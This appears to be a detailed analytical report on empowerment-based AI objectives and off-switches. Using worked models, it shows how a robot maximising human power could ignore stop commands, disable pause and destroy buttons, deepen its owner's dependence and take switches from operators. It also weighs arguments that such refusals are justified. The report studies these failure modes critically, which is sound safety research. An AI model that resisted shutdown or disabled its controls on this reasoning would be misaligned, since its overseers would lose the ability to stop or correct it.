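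The best replies to the essay concern that kind of disagreement. Charlie Steiner objected that an AI that wants him to be powerful would oppose his using that power for anything, since he might use it up. It would rather persuade him to want power for its own sake. Cannell largely accepted that empowerment favours conserving power rather than using it. He proposed that an AI should also learn people's values to cover their short-term wishes, which is why his title includes the word "almost".

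A commenter called JenniferRM raised a harder case, in which a person decides to end their life after 500 full years. An AI maximising that person's empowerment would object, because death reduces empowerment to zero. JenniferRM wrote that if she had to overpower the AI or negotiate with it to get something she might validly want, "we're back to corrigibility". Cannell answered that a fully aligned AI would prevent suicide too, because the same person in better circumstances would want it to.

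That answer is worrying for shutdown, whatever its merits for suicide, because pressing a destroy button also gives up an option for good. If an AI may overrule a person's irreversible decision on the grounds that a better-informed version of that person would have chosen differently, it could use the same reasoning to overrule the button press.

Another commenter described a machine that encrypts everything a person does and uses the result to determine the fate of the universe. The person's actions would make an enormous difference, so their channel capacity would be very high, but they couldn't steer the outcome towards anything they wanted. Goal-attainment power handles this case better, because someone who can't work out which action leads to which result will rarely attain a given goal. It has no similar advantage against Steiner's objection, because it too counts the goals a person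 could still attain.

### When the owner has just said "stop"

The case for protection is weakest right after the owner gives the command. The following example, which is not from any of these papers, leaves out the self-term and assumes that the owner can do everything else equally well without the robot. The robot decides whether to obey the command, and if it obeys, it stops for good. Both discount factors are 0.99, $\zeta = 2$, and the owner has a 1 in 100 chance of giving the command after each step.

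While the robot runs and is sure to obey, the command is worth 0.99 bits at every step, for a discounted total of about 50 bits. Once the robot has stopped, the owner has no further choice to make about it, so the total from then on is 0.

Now the owner says "stop". If the robot obeys, the human term gets nothing more from this option. If the robot ignores this command and obeys the next one, the human term gets about 49, so the robot ignores this command. At the next command the figures are the same, and the robot ignores that one too.

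The 49-bit figure is wrong because it depends on the robot obeying later, which the robot's way of deciding will always prevent. But the robot would still have no reason to obey if it predicted its own behaviour correctly. If it knows it will ignore every future command, the option is worth 0 bits to the owner whether the robot stops or carries on.

Comparing whole policies before the owner gives any command leads to a different answer, because always obeying is worth 50 and never obeying is worth 0. Heitzig and Potham reason this way when they write that the robot will eventually obey because otherwise the person could not have attained the goal in the first place. But their decision rule works one state at a time, scoring each action by the long-term power that follows from it. Both models assume obedience after the press. In the confirmation model, the robot acts on a confirmed order because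 it has already bound itself to do so, and in the button model, a press takes effect mechanically.

Choosing among whole policies still doesn't guarantee prompt obedience. The robot could also choose to obey only some of the time:

| Share of stop commands the robot obeys | Worth of the command at each step | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.99 bits | 50 |
| Half | 0.97 bits | 65 |
| One in eight | 0.89 bits | 79 |
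| One in a hundred | 0.32 bits | 32 |
| None | 0 bits | 0 |

The best policy for the human term ignores about seven out of eight off commands. An owner who really wants the robot off can keep repeating the command, and with a discount factor of 0.99 the wait hardly reduces the measured value of the option to switch it off. Each ignored command also leaves the robot running, which keeps that option open. The robot would be stalling to preserve its owner's power, without any concern for its own power.

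If the owner is modeled as less patient, with $\gamma_h$ at 0.5, always obeying becomes the best policy, worth 16 compared with 10 for obeying half the time. But $\gamma_h$ applies to all of a person's goals, so the robot would also give almost no weight to anything the owner needs ten or more steps to attain.

A binding commitment is a better remedy if the designers restrict what the robot can commit to. Given a free choice, it would commit to obeying one command in eight. If it can choose only between a stop command that always works and one that never does, it compares 50 with 0 and chooses the one that works. A switch that physically cuts the power limits the robot to this choice, because the robot can only leave it connected or disconnect it in advance. The human term therefore protects a mechanical switch more securely than a spoken request, even though both add nearly the same amount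 to the owner's measured power.

### What the experiments tested

The published experiments show that a robot can learn to help people without knowing their goals, but they provide little evidence about shutdown. Heitzig and Potham tested their approach in 2025 in a gridworld, a small simulated world made of square cells. One human wanted to reach a particular cell but was trapped behind a locked door. The robot didn't know which cell and treated every open cell as a possible goal. It learned by trial and error, with both discount factors at 0.99 and a reward based only on the human's power.

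In all five training runs, each with a different random seed, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and then move out of the way. The last step is the most relevant to control, because the robot stopped blocking the human's options. But the world contained no off-switch, and the robot lost nothing by moving aside. Five runs in one small world also can't show how the robot would behave in a more complicated setting.

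In a similar experiment by Franzmeyer and colleagues, which Cannell describes, an assistant's behavior depended on its planning horizon. The assistant tried to increase the number of states another agent could reach. With a long enough horizon, it opened a door for the other agent and got out of the way. With a shorter one, it blocked the other agent from entering a tunnel where that agent would have had fewer options. The tunnel led to a large reward, which the assistant had no information about. An assistant that blocks a person from entering a tunnel to preserve their options could have the same reason to block them from reaching a destroy button.

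*Assistance via Empowerment* (2020), by Du and colleagues, comes closest to testing what happens just after someone presses the button. A commenter on Cannell's essay raised the paper. Du and colleagues trained an AI copilot to help people land a spacecraft in a game. The copilot's objective combined the game's ordinary reward with a term for the pilot's empowerment. At moderate weights on that term, the copilot steadied the craft and helped people land. When the weight was too high, it tended to override the pilot and hover. A craft in the air can still go in many directions, and landing takes away those options, much as pressing a destroy button does.

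Cannell replied that the game is too short to be informative. In a longer mission with limited fuel, hovering would end in a crash, and a copilot that planned ahead would land to preserve the pilot's later options. This is a fair defence of the landing, but it works only because the pilot has more options after landing than after running out of fuel. An owner who shuts down a useful robot for good may have fewer options at every later step, and a longer horizon then gives the robot more reason to override the owner and preserve those options.

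Landing a spacecraft does not test whether an AI accepts being switched off. Myers and colleagues approximated channel capacity, which is hard to compute exactly, from learned representations of the world. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham discussed both this work and that of Du and colleagues, and mentioned no shutdown test in either. Their own 2026 paper is purely theoretical. In it, they announce a companion paper on estimating the measures at scale and testing the approach empirically, and call for independent researchers to look for ways the approach could fail.

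## A worked model of a pause button and a destroy button

In the examples so far, the owner either had a single switch or could manage equally well without the robot. Heitzig and Potham drop both simplifications in their 2026 paper. Their model has a pause button, a destroy button and a person who can do more while the robot is running. They conclude in Proposition 10 that, for most settings, the robot disables the destroy button and leaves the pause button working. The robot has no self-term, so it disables a button only because it calculates that the person will have more power that way.

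### The states and the person's power in each

The person has $y$ bits of power while the robot runs and $x$ bits while it doesn't. The dependence gap, $d = y - x$, is the power that the person has only because the robot is running. Each enabled button adds one bit, since Heitzig and Potham assume that the person's choices about the robot are independent of everything else the person can do.

| State of the robot | The person's power in bits |
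|---|---|
| Running, no button enabled | $y$ |
| Running, pause button enabled | $y + 1$ |
| Running, both buttons enabled | $y + 2$ |
| Paused, pause button enabled | $x + 1$ |
| Paused, both buttons enabled | $x + 2$ |
| Destroyed | $x$ |

After a pause, the person keeps the bit that comes with the pause button, because they can still choose between restarting the robot and leaving it off. If the robot is destroyed, they lose the bits from both buttons, because they have nothing left to decide about it.

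The robot can disable both buttons, enable only the pause button, or enable both. It predicts that at each step the person will want it paused with probability $p$ and destroyed with probability $q$. In Heitzig and Potham's formulas, $p$ is the same whether the robot is running or paused, so it is roughly the share of time the robot spends paused. With $p = 0.05$, the robot is off for about 72 minutes a day. Destruction is permanent, so with $q = 0.001$ the robot's expected lifetime is about 1,000 steps. The robot treats both probabilities as fixed, so the model leaves out the possibility that it could lower them by persuading the person.

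### What each policy is worth

Write $f(z)$ for the score that the robot gives to a step in which the person has $z$ bits, and $\gamma$ for the robot's discount factor. If the robot disables both buttons, the person has $y$ bits at every step, and the policy is worth

$$V_0 = \frac{f(y)}{1-\gamma}$$

With only the pause button enabled, the robot is either running or paused, and the two situations have different values at present but the same prospects:

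$$V_1 = f(y+1) + \gamma\big[p\,V_{\text{paused}} + (1-p)\,V_1\big]$$

$$V_{\text{paused}} = f(x+1) + \gamma\big[p\,V_{\text{paused}} + (1-p)\,V_1\big]$$

The terms in brackets are identical, so $V_{\text{paused}}$ equals $V_1$ minus $f(y+1)$ plus $f(x+1)$. Substituting this into the first equation and solving gives

$$V_1 = \frac{(1-\gamma p)\,f(y+1) + \gamma p\,f(x+1)}{1-\gamma}$$

This is a weighted average of the scores for running and paused steps. The third policy adds the chance of destruction, after which the person has $x$ bits for good, worth $f(x)/(1-\gamma)$. The same steps lead to

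$$V_2 = \frac{(1-\gamma p)\,f(y+2) + \gamma p\,f(x+2) + \gamma q\,\dfrac{f(x)}{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma(1-q)}$$

The robot picks the policy with the highest value. In the simplest case, $f(z) = z$, the robot adds up the person's bits over time. Suppose that the owner has 5 bits with the household robot and 3 without it, so $d = 2$, and that $p = 0.05$ and $q = 0.001$. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from either of Heitzig and Potham's papers.

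| Policy | Value at $\gamma = 0.99$ | Value at $\gamma = 0.999$ |
|---|---|---|
| No button | 500 | 5,000 |
| Pause button only | 590 | **5,900** |
| Both buttons | **655** | 4,951 |

The robot enables both buttons with the shorter horizon but disables the destroy button with the longer one, even though the owner is no more likely to press it. At $\gamma = 0.999$, having both buttons is worth slightly less than having neither, because the robot expects a press after about 1,000 steps and still gives a lot of weight to what happens afterwards.

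### When the robot leaves each button working

For the pause button, the comparison is between one bit gained at every step and $d$ bits lost on the steps when the robot is paused. The robot prefers the pause button to no button when

$$p\,\gamma\,d < 1$$

The robot would accept being off half the time if $d = 2$, and about a tenth of the time if $d = 10$.

Suppose now that the pause button already works and the robot considers enabling the destroy button for one more step. The person gains one bit straight away. With probability $q$ they press the button, and from the next step on they have only $x$ bits. Otherwise they would have had $y + 1$ bits, less the $\gamma p d$ that pauses would have cost on average. The loss is therefore $1 + d(1-\gamma p)$ bits at every later step, and a loss that lasts for good is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$ times its size. The robot adds the destroy button when

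$$q\,\gamma\,\big(1 + d(1-\gamma p)\big) < 1-\gamma$$

Heitzig and Potham give both conditions as approximations for a person with many bits of power in either state. Strictly, $d$ must also be small compared with $x$, so that their curved score is close to a straight line over the range that matters. The conditions are exact for a robot that adds up bits.

Heitzig and Potham also computed the best policy numerically for a person with 100 bits of power when the robot runs and 90 when it doesn't, with $\gamma = 0.99$. Unless $q$ was negligible, the robot disabled the destroy button and kept the pause button for $p$ below about 1/11. Adding up bits gives a limit of about 1/10 for the same person, so the approximation is close. If the person wants the robot paused nearly all the time, they have about $x + 1$ bits with the button and $y$ without it, so the robot keeps the button only if $d$ is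 less than 1.

They describe the pause button as safe unless $p$, $q$ or $d$ is too large. Although the pause button doesn't let anyone destroy the robot, $q$ matters because the robot can't enable the destroy button alone. With $d = 10$, $\gamma = 0.99$, $p = 0.15$ and $q = 0.0001$, the pause button alone is worth $-49$ relative to having no button, and the two buttons together are worth 41, so the robot enables both. If $q$ rises to 0.001, the pair is worth $-43$ and the robot disables both. At $q = 0.0001$, the destroy button alone would have been worth 89, more than any of the three policies in the model. A reversible button is no safer than an irreversible one if the person uses the first very often and the second very rarely.

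### Long horizons and the destroy button

The discount factor barely changes the limit on $p$ for the pause button. With $d = 10$, the limit is 0.101 at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 0.1001 at $\gamma = 0.999$. A pause lasts only as long as the person wants it to, so a robot that looks further ahead doesn't count more lost power per pause.

The destroy button depends much more on the horizon. The right-hand side of its condition is $1-\gamma$, which shrinks to zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1, while the left-hand side stays positive for any fixed $q$ above zero. So however rarely the owner would press the button, the robot will disable it if the horizon is long enough. The table gives the largest $q$ at which the robot enables the destroy button, for an owner who never uses the pause button.

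| Dependence gap | $\gamma = 0.99$ | $\gamma = 0.999$ | $\gamma = 0.9999$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 0.010 | 0.0010 | 0.00010 |
| 2 bits | 0.0034 | 0.00033 | 0.000033 |
| 10 bits | 0.0009 | 0.00009 | 0.000009 |

A robot with $d = 10$ and $\gamma = 0.99$ leaves the destroy button working only if it expects to survive for at least 1,089 steps. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the minimum is about 11,000 steps. If a step is a day, these are about 3 years and 30 years. Changing the length of a step makes little difference, because shorter steps lower the chance of a press at each step but also bring the discount factor closer to 1.

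In the first row of the table, $d = 0$, so the owner does equally well without the robot. Yet at $\gamma = 0.99$ the robot disables the destroy button if the owner has more than about a 1% chance of pressing it at each step. With both buttons, the owner has two extra bits until they press destroy and none afterwards, whereas the pause button alone gives them one extra bit permanently. The robot is protecting the owner's ability to choose whether it runs. Since it is useless to them, they seem to lose nothing by giving up that choice, so this part of its resistance looks like an artefact of counting every option as power.

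Heitzig and Potham's 2025 supplement has a similar case without an off-switch. A robot can offer a person a pill that puts them into a permanent coma. If the person can otherwise attain 100 goals, and $\gamma = 0.99$, the robot offers the pill only if the person's chance of taking it at each step is below about one in a million. The robot in the button model treats a press of its destroy button in much the same way, because the press also permanently reduces what the person can do.

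A robot that expects to make the person less powerful has no such objection. Heitzig and Potham assume that $y$ is larger than $x$, but the same formula applies when $d$ is negative. If the person never uses the pause, a robot that expects to reduce their power by more than one bit would leave the destroy button working at any $q$ and any horizon. This depends on the robot noticing the harm, because a robot that wrongly believes it adds 10 bits would disable the button just as a robot that really adds them would.

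The horizon effect also requires the loss to be permanent. Suppose an owner who destroys the robot gets an equally good replacement after 30 steps, and $d = 10$. This variant is not in the papers. The loss is then 11 bits for 30 steps, or about 330 bits, however far ahead the robot looks. The robot leaves the button working as long as $q$ is below about 0.003, even as $\gamma$ approaches 1. For a robot that values only human power, an available replacement would thus protect the destroy button more than any modest reduction in how often the owner is likely to press it.

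### The score in the proof doesn't match the objective

The limits so far come from adding up bits, whereas Heitzig and Potham's robot adds up penalties for lack of power. For one person with $y$ bits, aggregate power is $P = \xi y$, and the penalty for a step is $2^{-\eta P}$. With $c = \xi\eta$, the score for that step should be

$$f(y) = -2^{-cy}$$

In the proof of Proposition 10, however, they use

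$$f(y) = -y^{-c}$$

The two scores can give very different results. With $c = 1$, going from 100 bits to 90 raises the penalty by about 11% under the score in the proof, but multiplies it by $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ under the score from the objective.

The mismatch seems to have arisen when Heitzig and Potham changed the model's units. In the older version, from their 2025 supplement, they measured the person's power by the number of goals the person could attain, and each button added one goal. A person with $k$ goals has $\log_2 k$ bits, and $2^{-c\log_2 k} = k^{-c}$, so the score was correct in those units. In 2026 they measured power in bits, with each button adding a whole bit, but apparently kept the old score. The IDEAS index of research papers lists no corrected version of the 2026 paper.

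This recalculation appears in neither paper. It keeps the 2026 model and the formulas for $V_0$, $V_1$ and $V_2$, and changes only the score. It uses $d = 10$ and $c = 1$, and sets the penalty for a running step without buttons at 1 unit. The pause button adds one bit, which halves the penalty to 0.5. A paused step has a penalty of $2^{10}/2 = 512$. The button saves half a unit on a running step and adds 511.5 units when somebody uses it, so it is worth having only if $\gamma p$ is below $0.5/511.5 = 1/1023$.

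In general, the robot prefers the pause button to no button when

$$\gamma p < \frac{2^c - 1}{2^{cd} - 1}$$

For the destroy button, with a person who never uses the pause, the condition becomes

$$\gamma q < (1-\gamma)\,\frac{2^c - 1}{2^c\,\big(2^{c(d+1)} - 1\big)}$$

The table compares these limits at $c = 1$ with the limits from adding up bits.

| Dependence gap | Limit on $\gamma p$, bits added up | Limit on $\gamma p$, $c = 1$ | Limit on $q$ at $\gamma = 0.99$, bits added up | Limit on $q$ at $\gamma = 0.99$, $c = 1$ |
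|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 1 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.0017 |
| 2 bits | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.003 | 0.0007 |
| 5 bits | 1/5 | 1/31 | 0.0017 | 0.00008 |
| 10 bits | 1/10 | 1/1023 | 0.0009 | 0.0000025 |

For the person with 90 and 100 bits, the robot therefore leaves the pause button working only if it expects to be off for no more than about one step in a thousand. That is about a minute and a half a day, so the robot would disable a pause button that its owner used every night. In Heitzig and Potham's simulation, the limit is one step in eleven, or more than two hours a day.

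The correction changes little when the person depends on the robot only slightly. If the robot adds one bit or less, the pause limit is at least 1 for every positive $c$, so the robot keeps the button however much time it expects to spend switched off. For large gaps, whether the robot allows pauses depends heavily on $c$.

For small $c$, $2^c - 1$ is close to $c\ln 2$ and $2^{cd} - 1$ is close to $cd\ln 2$, so their ratio is close to $1/d$. As $c$ approaches 0, this gives the papers' condition, $p\gamma d < 1$. With $d = 10$, the limit on $\gamma p$ is 0.001 at $c = 1$, 0.072 at $c = 0.1$ and 0.097 at $c = 0.01$. The fraction in the destroy condition similarly tends to $1/(1+d)$.

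So a designer could protect the pause button by choosing a small $c$. The 2026 paper permits this, since it requires only that $\xi$ and $\eta$ be positive. The 2025 paper recommended $\xi$ of at least 1 and $\eta$ above 1, which makes $c$ larger than 1, and its gridworld experiment used $c = 1.1$. Reducing $c$ also has a drawback, because $\eta$ discourages the robot from making people helpless for a while in return for more power later. A pause is a temporary loss of power too, and the robot's score doesn't reflect that the person chose it, so $\eta$ also gives the robot a reason to stop the person from choosing a pause.

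### Buttons worth less than a bit, and more than one person

A button can be worth less than one bit if, say, the owner needs 50 steps to reach it. If the button adds $b$ bits and the robot adds $d$ bits, the pause condition becomes $p\gamma d < b$. With $d = 10$, the robot leaves a cellar switch worth 0.45 bits intact only if it expects to be off less than about 4.5% of the time, compared with about 10% for a switch worth a full bit.

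The 2025 version of the model is an extreme case of this. Each button gives a person who can attain 100 goals one more, which adds only 0.014 bits. With $p = q = 0.01$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $c = 1$, Heitzig and Potham reported that the robot would disable both buttons only if the person could attain about one goal without it.

That figure is much too low because the equation behind it leaves out the chance that the person destroys the robot while it is running. The formulas in the 2026 paper include this chance, and with the same numbers they give a threshold of about 49 goals. The robot would therefore disable a pause button that it expected the person to use 1% of the time if the person could attain fewer than about half as many goals without its help as with it. Another of the 2025 figures is correct. With $q$ at 0.001, the robot enables both buttons if the person could attain at least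 92 goals alone.

Proposition 10 covers a single person. If several people in a household depend on the robot but only one can reach the pause button, that person alone gains the extra bit, while everyone loses the robot's help during a pause. With four people, $d = 2$ for each of them and $\xi = \eta = 1$, the limit on $\gamma p$ falls from 1/3 to 1/21. If all four can use the button, each gains a bit and the limit returns to 1/3. These figures extend the recalculation and aren't from the papers. They suggest that an AI serving many people would have a stronger reason to disable a button that only its operator can press.

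### A robot that maximises only softly

The proof also assumes that the robot always takes the best available action, although Heitzig and Potham recommend softer maximisation. In their 2025 gridworld experiment, they set $\beta_r$, which controls how strongly the robot maximises, to 5.

With that value and $\gamma = 0.99$, the robot would barely favour enabling the pause button. Suppose $c = 1$, the person never presses anything, and the robot chooses again at every step whether to enable the pause button. Leaving it disabled for one step doubles the penalty for that step but raises the total penalty over the whole future by less than 1%. A robot with $\beta_r = 5$ would therefore enable the button only about 51% of the time. Reaching 99% would require a $\beta_r$ of about 470.

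If the robot had to choose only once, $\beta_r = 5$ would be enough to favour enabling the button by 32 to 1, because the whole future would depend on that choice. A designer who wants both soft maximisation and a dependable switch would therefore do better to make the robot decide once whether to enable the switch than to let it decide at every step. This calculation is also new to this report.

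### Adding a self-term

A self-term is easy to add to this model, though neither Heitzig and Potham nor Salge and Polani have done so. Let the robot have $e$ bits of empowerment while it runs and none while it is paused or destroyed. Let $w$ be the weight of the self-term when the human term has weight 1.

If the robot simply adds up bits, a running step is worth $w e$ more than before and a step when it is off is worth the same as before. The gap between the two grows from $d$ to $d + we$, and the two conditions become

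$$p\,\gamma\,(d + we) < 1$$

$$q\,\gamma\,\big(1 + (d + we)(1-\gamma p)\big) < 1-\gamma$$

The self-term acts like extra dependence on the AI. A robot with 100 bits of empowerment and a self-term weight of $w = 0.1$ would treat an owner who doesn't need it as if the owner relied on it for 10 bits. So with the pause button, the human term can outweigh a self-term at any horizon if pauses are rare enough. But the robot disables the destroy button at a long enough horizon, even with $w = 0$.

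A small self-term can still decide a close case. In the earlier example with $we = 0.3$, $d = 0$, $q = 0.001$ and $\gamma = 0.999$, the destroy button was the only button, and the owner's gain from a working one was about three times the loss to the self-term. Now suppose the owner also has a pause button, which they never use. Without the self-term, the owner's extra power totals 1,000.5 with both buttons and 1,000 with the pause button alone, so the robot narrowly prefers to enable both. With the self-term, the totals are about 1,151 and 1,300, so the robot disables the destroy button.

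The equivalence holds for the curved score only if the designer adds the self-term to the human's bits before the robot converts them into a penalty. Then $d + we$ again replaces $d$, and with $d = 2$, $we = 0.3$ and $c = 1$, the limit on $\gamma p$ falls from 1/3 to about 1/4. If the designer adds $we$ to the penalty after the conversion, the self-term can outweigh the human term. Consider a person with 10 bits of power whether or not the robot runs. The pause button reduces their penalty by only 0.0005 per step, while each paused step reduces the self-term by 0.3. The robot would disable the button if it expected to spend more than about one step in 600 paused. For a person with 20 bits, the figure is one in 600,000. The robot would therefore give people's control of the switch less weight relative to its own empowerment when they already have more power.

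Replacement also distinguishes the effect of dependence from that of a self-term. With $d = 10$ and an equally good robot arriving after 30 steps, a robot with the human term alone accepted a destroy button with $q$ up to about 0.003 at any horizon. The self-term counts only this robot's influence, so destruction is still a permanent loss under that term. With $we = 0.3$ and bits added up, the limit on $q$ falls to about 0.0016 at $\gamma = 0.999$ and 0.0003 at $\gamma = 0.9999$, and keeps falling towards zero as the horizon lengthens.

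## When people have fewer options without the AI

In Heitzig and Potham's button model, the dependence gap $d$ is a fixed number that the robot knows. In a real household the gap would change over time, partly because of what the robot does, and the robot would have to estimate it. A wider gap makes the robot less willing to leave either button working, so the robot's own actions could change that willingness.

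### What widens the gap

Sometimes the gap between what the owner can do with the robot and without it widens because the robot helps, as when the owner can bring about 32 household outcomes with it and only 8 alone. The gap also widens if the owner forgets how to cook, or if the grocer who used to deliver goes out of business. The robot may also underestimate what its owner can do alone, and then act as if the gap had widened when it hasn't.

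Since $d = y - x$, one more bit with the robot has the same effect on the buttons as one bit less without it. If either change widens the gap from 2 bits to 3, the limit on $\gamma p$ for the pause button falls from 1/2 to 1/3 when the robot adds up bits, and from 1/3 to 1/7 under the penalty score with $c = 1$. The robot becomes equally reluctant to be paused whether the owner gains a bit with it or loses a bit without it, even though the gain leaves the owner better off and the loss leaves them worse off.

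The owner can therefore lose the power to switch the robot off just because the robot gives real help. Suppose the owner turns the robot off for eight hours every night. A robot that adds up bits allows this until the gap reaches about 3 bits, when the owner has eight times as many options with the robot as without it. Under the penalty score, the limit is about 2 bits, or four times as many options.

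### Evidence that people lose skills

Experiments with chatbots suggest that AI help can also make people perform worse on their own. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some participants an AI assistant for a series of fraction problems, then removed it without warning and set three more problems. In the first experiment, people who had used the assistant solved 57% of the final problems, compared with 74% in a control group that never had it, and they skipped more of them.

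Part of that difference may have arisen because people who couldn't do fractions could use the AI to pass the check meant to exclude weak participants. Liu and colleagues fixed this in a second experiment with 585 participants, and the difference shrank to 71% against 77%. The loss was concentrated among people who said they had mostly asked for answers. Those who had asked for hints did about as well as the control group, but participants chose how to use the assistant, so this comparison doesn't show that asking for answers caused the loss.

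In a larger trial, described in *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), Bastani and colleagues gave about 1,000 high-school students either GPT-4 or no AI while they practised mathematics. Students with GPT-4 did 48% better during practice and 17% worse in a later exam without it. As a rough illustration, suppose these ratios applied to a student's chance of attaining each goal they might have. With $\zeta = 2$, power with the AI would rise by 1.1 bits and power without it would fall by 0.5 bits, so about a third of the increase in the gap between them would come from lost ability.

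Not every study finds a loss. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a randomized experiment in which earlier use of an AI assistant did not measurably harm people's performance once it was gone, and less-educated participants did slightly better than they would have without the earlier use. All these experiments measure performance soon after fairly brief use, so they don't show how much an owner would forget in ten years or how quickly the owner would relearn it.

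### When people keep a switch but can't afford to use it

Organizations can also lose their alternatives to an AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes an organization that keeps the legal authority and physical access to stop an AI but has no workable way to operate without it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies a method from safety engineering, says that the people in charge may refuse to take a system offline because they would lose revenue or because they have staked their reputations on it.

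In the button model, this reluctance gives the AI less reason to disable its buttons, because people who depend heavily on it press them less often, which lowers $p$ and $q$. A hospital that would have to cancel every operation without its robot might well press the destroy button less than once in 1,100 steps. A robot with $d = 10$ and $\gamma = 0.99$ would then leave the button working, though nobody would dare to press it.

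*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends keeping independent fallback systems, retaining expertise and rehearsing the changeover. These measures increase what people can do without the AI, which narrows the gap between their options with and without it, both in practice and in the robot's calculation.

### Why a helpful robot might neglect these alternatives

Heitzig and Potham expect their robot, which values human power, to teach people useful skills. But the robot counts what its owner can do without it only for the time when it expects to be off, so only that time gives it a reason to keep the owner able to manage alone.

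Consider an illustration that isn't in their papers. The owner has 5 bits with the robot and 3 without it, and pauses it a quarter of the time. The robot could refit the kitchen for its own arms. This would double the outcomes available with its help, from 32 to 64, but leave the owner only 2 outcomes when it is off, down from 8. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a robot that adds up bits would make this comparison:

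| Robot's choice | Owner's average power |
|---|---|
| Old kitchen, no button | 5.00 bits |
| Old kitchen, pause button | 5.51 bits |
| New kitchen, pause button | 5.76 bits |
| New kitchen, no button | **6.00 bits** |

The robot leaves the pause button alone with the old kitchen, but after refitting the kitchen it disables the button because pauses would now reduce human power too much. Both steps increase human power by the robot's own measure. Once the button is disabled, the robot never expects to be off, so it places no value on what the owner can do without it. It then has no reason to teach the owner to cook, unless that skill is also useful while the robot is running.

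### Are such refusals bad?

Heitzig and Potham say it isn't clear that their robot's refusals to be paused or destroyed are undesirable, because the robot refuses only when doing so increases total human power.

Life support is the best case for letting an AI ignore its pause button when people have fewer options without it. Suppose an AI runs a ventilator for a patient who operates a tablet with eye movements. The patient has 4 bits of power while the machine runs and none if it stops, since even a ten-minute pause would be fatal. If a cleaner bumps the pause button by accident, nobody would want the AI to obey.

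However, the AI would reach the same result if the patient had asked for the ventilator to be turned off after months of thought. The button model includes the chance of a press and the power that people lose afterwards, but not who pressed or why. The hospital can also deal with the elbow by keeping a second ventilator beside the bed. The gap then almost disappears, and the AI can allow the pause.

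The opposing argument is that the AI itself estimates how indispensable it is, and people most need an off switch when that estimate is wrong. When Heitzig and Potham defended an AI's refusal to be switched off, they referred to human power in 2025 and to human power as measured by their formula in 2026. Even the later wording is generous, because the AI applies the formula to its own model of the world. Heitzig and Potham warn in both papers that training could produce convenient but inaccurate models, which they call "wishful thinking", and that the model of human behaviour is especially at risk.

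### Mistaken presses and mistaken robots

This illustration, which is not from any paper, compares the harm from obeying mistaken presses of the destroy button with the harm from trusting mistaken robots. Suppose many owners each have a robot that calculates that it adds 10 bits to its owner's power. Most of the robots are right, but some take away 10 bits. The owner of a harmful robot has a 1 in 20 chance of pressing the button at each step, while the owner of a helpful one presses it only by accident. The discount factor is 0.999, and the calculation leaves out the one bit that the button itself is worth.

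A working button saves the owner of a harmful robot about 9,800 bits, while the owner of a helpful robot loses about 910 bits by having one if they press it by accident once in 10,000 steps. The table shows how many of the robots must be harmful before the owners as a group do better with working buttons.

| Accidental presses of the destroy button | Share of robots that must be wrong |
|---|---|
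| 1 in 1,000 steps | 34% |
| 1 in 10,000 steps | 8.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 steps | 1% |

So the argument for refusal can hold for a destroy button if robots are very reliable and people are careless, but it is much weaker for a pause button. If an accidental pause lasts five steps and happens once in 10,000 steps, the owner of a helpful robot loses only about 5 bits in total. Working pause buttons are then better for the group if as few as one in about 2,000 robots is wrong, as long as the owners of harmful robots leave them paused.

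The robot in the button model can't make this comparison because it treats the chance of a press as the same whether or not it is helping. If it were uncertain about its own usefulness, a press would be evidence that it was doing harm.

### Why the estimate may be too high

A household robot sees its owner mostly when it is there to help. It can't watch how they manage without it while it is paused, and if it has disabled the button, it never gets the chance to find out. So it has to estimate $x$ from its model of human behaviour, which is what Heitzig and Potham worry about most.

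The robot may also mistake a temporary setback for a permanent one. Liu and colleagues tested people on only three problems after taking the assistant away, and people did worst right after losing it. People who have to manage for longer may practise, ask a neighbour or buy another machine. The button model leaves out this recovery because it keeps $x$ constant forever. At $\gamma = 0.999$, a permanent loss of 10 bits adds up to 10,000 bits. If the owner recovers half of the remaining loss every 50 steps, the true total is about 680, so the robot would overestimate the harm of its own destruction about fifteenfold.

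Under the penalty score, small errors also matter more. With $c = 1$, a true gap of 5 bits allows the robot to be off for up to about one step in 31. If the robot overestimates the gap by 2 bits, it allows itself to be off for only one step in 127.

### When one person holds the switch and another depends on the AI

In hospitals, companies and power grids, the person who can stop an AI is usually not the one who depends on it, so the AI has to weigh one person's power to stop it against another person's reliance on it.

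Heitzig and Potham handle such conflicts through the inequality parameter $\xi$. Corollary 4.1, their result about the bedridden person's last bit, protects that bit against gains to at most $2^{\xi} - 1$ other people who have 1 bit each. With $\xi = 1$, that is only one other person. If two others both rise from 1 bit to more than 2, the total penalty falls even though the first person has lost their last bit. Protecting someone's last bit against gains to a million others would require $\xi$ of about 20, and against gains to everyone on earth about 33. Heitzig and Potham concede that this much aversion to inequality may look extreme, but defend it by appealing to the idea that each person has some minimal rights.

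Whether this helps protect the off-switch depends on who holds it. In an example that is not from their papers, an operator holds the pause button and doesn't otherwise depend on the robot. A second person has 3 bits of power while the robot runs and 1 bit when it is off. With $\xi = \eta = 1$, each person's penalty at each step is $2^{-I}$, where $I$ is their power in bits.

If the operator has no power except the button, disabling it raises their penalty from 1/2 to 1, an increase of 1/2. A pause raises the second person's penalty from 1/8 to 1/2, an increase of 3/8. The robot therefore leaves the button working however often it expects the operator to use it. But if the operator has 10 bits of other power, the button lowers their penalty by just 1/2048. Dividing this by 3/8 gives 1/768, and the robot disables the button if $\gamma p$ is above that limit.

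| Operator's power apart from the button | Limit on $\gamma p$ with $\xi = 1$ | Limit on $\gamma p$ with $\xi = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | None | None |
| 1 bit | 2/3 | 8/9 |
| 3 bits | 1/6 | 1/72 |
| 5 bits | 1/24 | 1/4,608 |
| 10 bits | 1/768 | About 1 in 151 million |

Increasing $\xi$ gives an off-switch more protection if its holder has almost no other power, but removes nearly all protection if the holder is powerful. Engineers, executives or officials, who have plenty of other power, are likely to hold the off-switches of important AI systems. The people who depend on those systems will often have much less power. The aversion to inequality that keeps the robot from disempowering a weak person would then give it a reason to take the switch away from its operator.

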